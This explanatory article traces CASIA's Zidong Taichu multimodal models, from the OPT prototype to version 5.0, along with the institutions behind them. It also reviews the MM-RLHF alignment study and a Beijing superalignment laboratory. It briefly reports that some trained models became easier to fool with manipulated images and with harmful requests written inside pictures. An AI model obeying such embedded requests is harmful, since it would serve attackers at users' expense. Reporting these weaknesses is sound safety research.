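Wang Jinqiao, a computer vision researcher who came to CASIA as a doctoral student in 2004, leads the Zidong Taichu project. He recounted its history in *【企业风采】更懂世界杯！海淀全栈国产AI，你的专属球搭子来了！* (2026), a company profile from the business federation of Beijing's Haidian district (海淀工商联). The turning point was 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a text model that could translate, parse sentences and identify names although it had been trained only to continue text. Xu Bo, then CASIA's director, led a successful bid to the Chinese Academy of Sciences for a multimodal model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2021 CASIA opened a research centre for foundation models and merged its image, text and audio teams there.

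The Chinese Academy of Sciences also dates the work to 2020, but *From Perception to Cognition*, an article from Huawei's AI software project MindSpore, puts the start in 2019. The two dates may refer to different stages. According to *多模态大模型的实践与思考* (2024), slides from a talk by Zhu Yousong, a researcher at the centre, the three teams worked separately until 2020. They had a model with about 10 billion parameters in January 2021 and finished debugging the 100-billion-parameter model that July.

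They trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Wang recalled that chips overheated and network connections failed so often that the team saved its progress every two hours and kept someone watching the servers. Wang also said Huawei's chip was the only option because the supply of Nvidia's A100 to China was restricted. But the United States did not restrict A100 exports until 2022, after the first version came out, so Wang may have been mixing up two periods. The academy's project called for Chinese technology anyway.

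CASIA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences describe the result as the world's first multimodal model with 100 billion parameters. This could be true only of models that handle text, images and sound together, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced Wu Dao 2.0, a larger model for text and images, a month earlier.

### Did the models give the laboratory its name?

No known source shows that Zidong Taichu influenced MAIS's name, and the evidence that it did is circumstantial. By the time the science ministry approved MAIS, multimodal models were CASIA's most prominent project, and the institute's director had helped to start it. CASIA also heads an industry alliance built around Zidong Taichu. The alliance had nearly 70 members by the spring of 2023, and its Chinese name, like the laboratory's, includes the phrase *duomotai rengong zhineng* ("multimodal artificial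 intelligence"), though it isn't clear which used the phrase first.

But CASIA had other reasons to choose the word "multimodal". NLPR had worked on multimodal interaction and biometrics since at least 2007, and the merged laboratory needed a name that covered cameras, speech and the sensors on Qiao Hong's robots. Given the timing, the foundation models seem likely to have had some influence on the name, but this is a guess.

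### How OPT joined text, images and sound

*OPT* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2021) described an early CASIA model for images, text and audio, called the Omni-Perception Pre-Trainer. (The first author is Liu Jing, not NLPR's director Liu Cheng-Lin.) The model was trained on photographs, each with a written caption and a recording of someone describing the picture.

Each kind of data first goes through its own encoder, which turns it into a list of vectors, or rows of numbers. The text encoder splits the caption into words and parts of words. The image encoder uses an existing object detector to pick out 10 to 100 regions of the photograph and records what each region looks like and where it is. For sound, an existing speech model, wav2vec 2.0, divides the recording into short clips.

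The three lists, *T* for text, *V* for vision and *A* for audio, then go end to end into a shared cross-modal encoder:

*M* = CrossEncoder([*T*; *V*; *A*])

This encoder is a Transformer, a neural network in which every item in a sequence can draw on every other item. If the photograph shows a candle, the vector for the word "candle" can take in information from the part of the picture that shows it and from the moment when the speaker mentions it, because everything is in one sequence. The output, *M*, is a new list in which each item reflects all three sources.

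One decoder generates text from *M*. A second predicts an 8-by-8 grid of codes, which a separately trained network turns into a 64-by-64-pixel image.

The model learns through three kinds of exercise:

1. At the level of tokens (single words, image regions or sound clips), the software hides 15 percent of the words or regions, and some of the sound, and the model fills the gaps from what is left. For words, training minimizes −log *P*(hidden words | remaining words, *V*, *A*), which is small when the model gives the right words a high probability.
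2. At the level of modalities, the software hides a whole input, such as the entire recording. Each of the three disappears with a probability of 0.3, but never all of them at once, so roughly a third of the examples stay complete. The decoders have to rebuild the text and the picture. This prepares the model for users who supply only one or two kinds of data.
3. At the level of samples, the software swaps one or two of the inputs for ones from other examples, and the model works out which still belong together. There are five possible answers: all three match, one of the three pairs matches, or nothing does.

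Liu and colleagues tested the exercises by leaving out one at a time. With all three inputs, the full model scored 58.1 out of 100 at naming the contents of pictures. It scored 50.7 without the matching exercise and 51.0 without the second exercise. Removing the gap-filling for just one kind of data lowered the score less, to between 52.6 and 54.2.

One example illustrates why combining a photograph with a recording helps. OPT described a screen with a logo when given only a photograph of a screen, and a book with text on it when given only the recording. With both, it correctly described a screen with text.

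The gain varied a lot by task. When the researchers searched for a photograph by its caption, the right one came first 42 percent of the time, and adding the spoken description raised this to 57 percent. In speech recognition, adding the picture reduced the share of wrong words only from 31.4 to 30.2 percent. Baidu's commercial service got 48.4 percent wrong on the same recordings, but the comparison favours OPT because it had trained on similar ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the generated pictures still needed improvement.

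### Was OPT the first Zidong Taichu?

OPT was far too small to be the 100-billion-parameter model. Its shared encoder has the same design as BERT-base, a Google language model with about 110 million parameters. The team trained OPT on four graphics processors, mainly with about 640,000 photographs. The paper does not mention Zidong Taichu.

OPT was very probably a prototype of Zidong Taichu 1.0, though. Wang is the last author of the OPT paper, which came out in the same month as version 1.0. Zhu Yousong describes the same training for version 1.0, at the level of tokens, modalities and samples, but doesn't name OPT. Liu and colleagues had left open the problem of collecting examples in which a picture, a text and a recording all match. Version 1.0 dealt with this because it could learn from any two of the three, even if they were only loosely related, and it had 900 million such items to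 learn from. According to Zhu, it could do more than 50 tasks, including drawing a picture from a sound.

### Versions 2.0 to 5.0

Xu unveiled version 2.0 in Shanghai on 16 June 2023. The first version worked with speech, images and text, and the new one added video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) reported. A point cloud is a set of measured positions in space, such as a laser scanner produces. According to MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0*, CASIA made the change because it had found, in using version 1.0, that industry also needed to process data from cameras and sensors. MindSpore also reports that Xu demonstrated music generation and navigation through 3D scenes at the launch.

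Most published results for the models come from the people who built them. Zhu Yousong reported that a Taichu model scored 6.20 on AlignBench, a test of Chinese language and reasoning, compared with 7.58 for a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5.68 for the older GPT-3.5. AlignBench uses only text, so the result doesn't measure how well the model handles images or sound.

The same talk described a move away from the OPT design. CASIA researchers had a language model write its answer as text, even when the answer was a location in an image, instead of adding a decoder for each task. Their model Griffon locates an object by writing the corner coordinates of a box around it as ordinary numbers between 0 and 1. They trained it on 6 million examples of objects and their positions, then on 500,000 instructions. Zhu Yousong hoped that later models would also do without separate encoders.

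China Daily (2024) reported the launch of version 3.0 at a forum in Wuhan. Wang says its main advance is reasoning across different kinds of data. Version 4.0 followed in 2025 and can enlarge or rotate a picture while working on a question. Hubei Daily (2025) reported in *全球首款国产化深度推理大模型紫东太初“模”力全开* that it can also answer questions about a three-hour video within seconds. A journalist from the newspaper watched it estimate how many more shots a snooker player needed to win, but the article gave no error rates.

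The newest version, ZDTaichu5.0-9B, came out on 15 September 2026, and others can download and adapt it. It has about 9 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the first version. Its developer says it came first among general models of its size on eight of nine tests of spatial understanding, according to 第一财经's *紫东太初开源ZDTaichu5.0‑9B* (2026). Such tests check, for instance, whether a model can tell that a cup seen from two sides is the same cup. A promotional article, 甲子光年's *物理AI拐点已至* (2026), reports that the model scored 78.27 on one of the tests, MindCube-tiny, about 21 points more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

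The model passes its internal representation through the same processing several times before answering difficult questions, but not easy ones. The company also published its method for preparing training data, from removing duplicates to labelling spatial skills, so that robot makers can train the model further on their own recordings.

Version 5.0 is meant to help robots understand a space and plan what to do in it. That brings Zidong Taichu close to MAIS's stated mission of linking perception to control, and a robot from Qiao's team could in principle use such a model. But neither outlet mentions MAIS, and two groups at one institute could have taken up the same problem independently, especially when much of the industry is working on robots.

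### Four organizations

Wang's team divides its work among three bodies, none of which is MAIS. The roles for the first three entries in the table come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

| Organization | Role | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Zidong Taichu research centre, CASIA | Theoretical research | Wang, executive deputy director in 2023 |
| Wuhan AI Research | Key technologies and engineering | Wang, president |
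| Zhongke Zidong Taichu (Beijing) Technology | Products and sales | Wang, chairman |
| MAIS | State key laboratory; no published role in Zidong Taichu | Qiao, director |

The company, the youngest of the three, registered in early 2024. Haidian district gave it free office space for its first six months. Its general manager, Liu Hao, told Hubei Daily that revenue might reach 100 million yuan in 2025.

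In practice the division is less clear. Hubei Daily credits the model to Wuhan AI Research alone in one paragraph and to CASIA and Wuhan AI Research together in another. Wang holds a senior post in all three bodies, and CASIA could count the same model as an achievement of both the centre and the laboratory. This makes MAIS hard to judge, because an outsider could not separate the laboratory's work from the centre's.

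### What author affiliations show

Affiliations listed on papers confirm the overlap between CASIA and Wuhan AI Research. *MME-Industry* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of multimodal models on industrial questions. Three of its six authors, Wang, Zhu Guibo and Dong Yi, list both institutions. The other three list only Wuhan AI Research.

The link to MAIS is weaker. Wang and Zhu Guibo gave email addresses at NLPR's old domain, nlpr.ia.ac.cn, as did most of the OPT team in 2021 and Zhu Yousong in 2024, which ties Zidong Taichu firmly to the people of the old laboratory. Some of the Zidong Taichu team may formally belong to MAIS, since it took over much of NLPR and at least one MAIS researcher, Yan Huang, still uses the same domain. But researchers can keep an email address after a transfer, and none of these researchers names MAIS in the works mentioned here.

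### MM-RLHF, a study of alignment

CASIA researchers also work on multimodal models outside Zidong Taichu. In *MM-RLHF*, a large study of alignment (training a model to answer as people would want), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether human feedback could improve multimodal models in general or only fix particular faults, such as describing objects that aren't in the picture.

They selected about 30,000 varied questions from a pool of 10 million about images, plus sets on video and safety. Several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered them. More than 50 people then spent two months scoring and ranking the answers for helpfulness, accuracy and ethics, and wrote down their reasons. A question that needed a long answer could take over eight minutes. This work produced more than 120,000 pairs of answers in which one was better than the other.

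The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. Their model writes a critique first and bases the score on it. In a small test of 170 pairs, a version without critiques ranked every answer to a question correctly about 50 percent of the time. Training on the annotators' notes added 5 percentage points. The notes were short, so the team had GPT-4o expand them, which brought the total gain to 17 points.

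The last step was to train the multimodal models themselves, with a variant of a method called direct preference optimization. For each pair, let *D* be how much more the model has shifted towards the better answer than towards the worse one, compared with where it started. Training minimizes

−log σ(*βD*)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as *D* grows. The usual method gives *β* the same value for every pair. Zhang and colleagues let it depend on the margin *δ* between the reward model's two scores:

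*β*(*δ*) = *β*₀(1 + *w*(1 − e^(−*kδ*)))

Here *β*₀ is the starting value, and *w* and *k* are settings the researchers choose. If both are 1, a pair with equal scores gets *β*₀, a pair with a margin of 2 gets about 1.86*β*₀, and no pair gets more than 2*β*₀. Pairs with larger margins therefore influence the model more, up to a limit.

The biggest gains were in conversation and safety. For LLaVA-OV-7B, the largest of the three models Zhang and colleagues trained, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2 to 13.9 percent. They write that the training cut unsafe behaviour by at least half, but their table shows a reduction that large only for this model. The rate fell by 28 percent for the smaller LLaVA-OV-0.5B, from 65.4 to 47.1 percent, and by less than a third for the third model.

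Some safety scores got worse. LLaVA-OV-7B became slightly easier to fool with one type of manipulated image, and its score for identifying risks dropped from 82 to 76 percent. The 0.5B model became more vulnerable to harmful requests written inside pictures. The researchers built the safety test themselves, partly from existing tests, so results on an outside test would be more convincing.

Ten of the 20 authors list CASIA as an affiliation, including Tan Tieniu, NLPR's former director, who also lists Nanjing University. The rest come from the video company Kuaishou, Alibaba, Meta and several universities, and Zhang did the work as an intern at Kuaishou. No author lists MAIS, and none of the three models they trained was a Zidong Taichu model. The study is good evidence that people from the old NLPR work on alignment, but it can't be credited to the new laboratory on this basis.

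### The superalignment laboratory

CASIA leads a separate laboratory for AI safety, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. "Superalignment" means keeping AI systems under human guidance even when they are more capable than people. The laboratory first appeared publicly at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, as part of a group of institutions that the city had brought together to work on AI safety, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Liu Chao, a professor at Beijing Normal University, is one of the laboratory's deputy directors.

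According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, the laboratory's stated task is to find methods for overseeing and controlling frontier models and, eventually, superintelligence, and to test those methods on current models. Its title identifies it as a Beijing municipal key laboratory, a lower tier than MAIS's national designation.

Qiao did not mention safety when setting out MAIS's mission in 2023. The audience was water engineers, so the omission does not rule out safety research at MAIS. But CASIA has a separate laboratory for safety, with different partners, and an outsider looking for this research would do best to start there.
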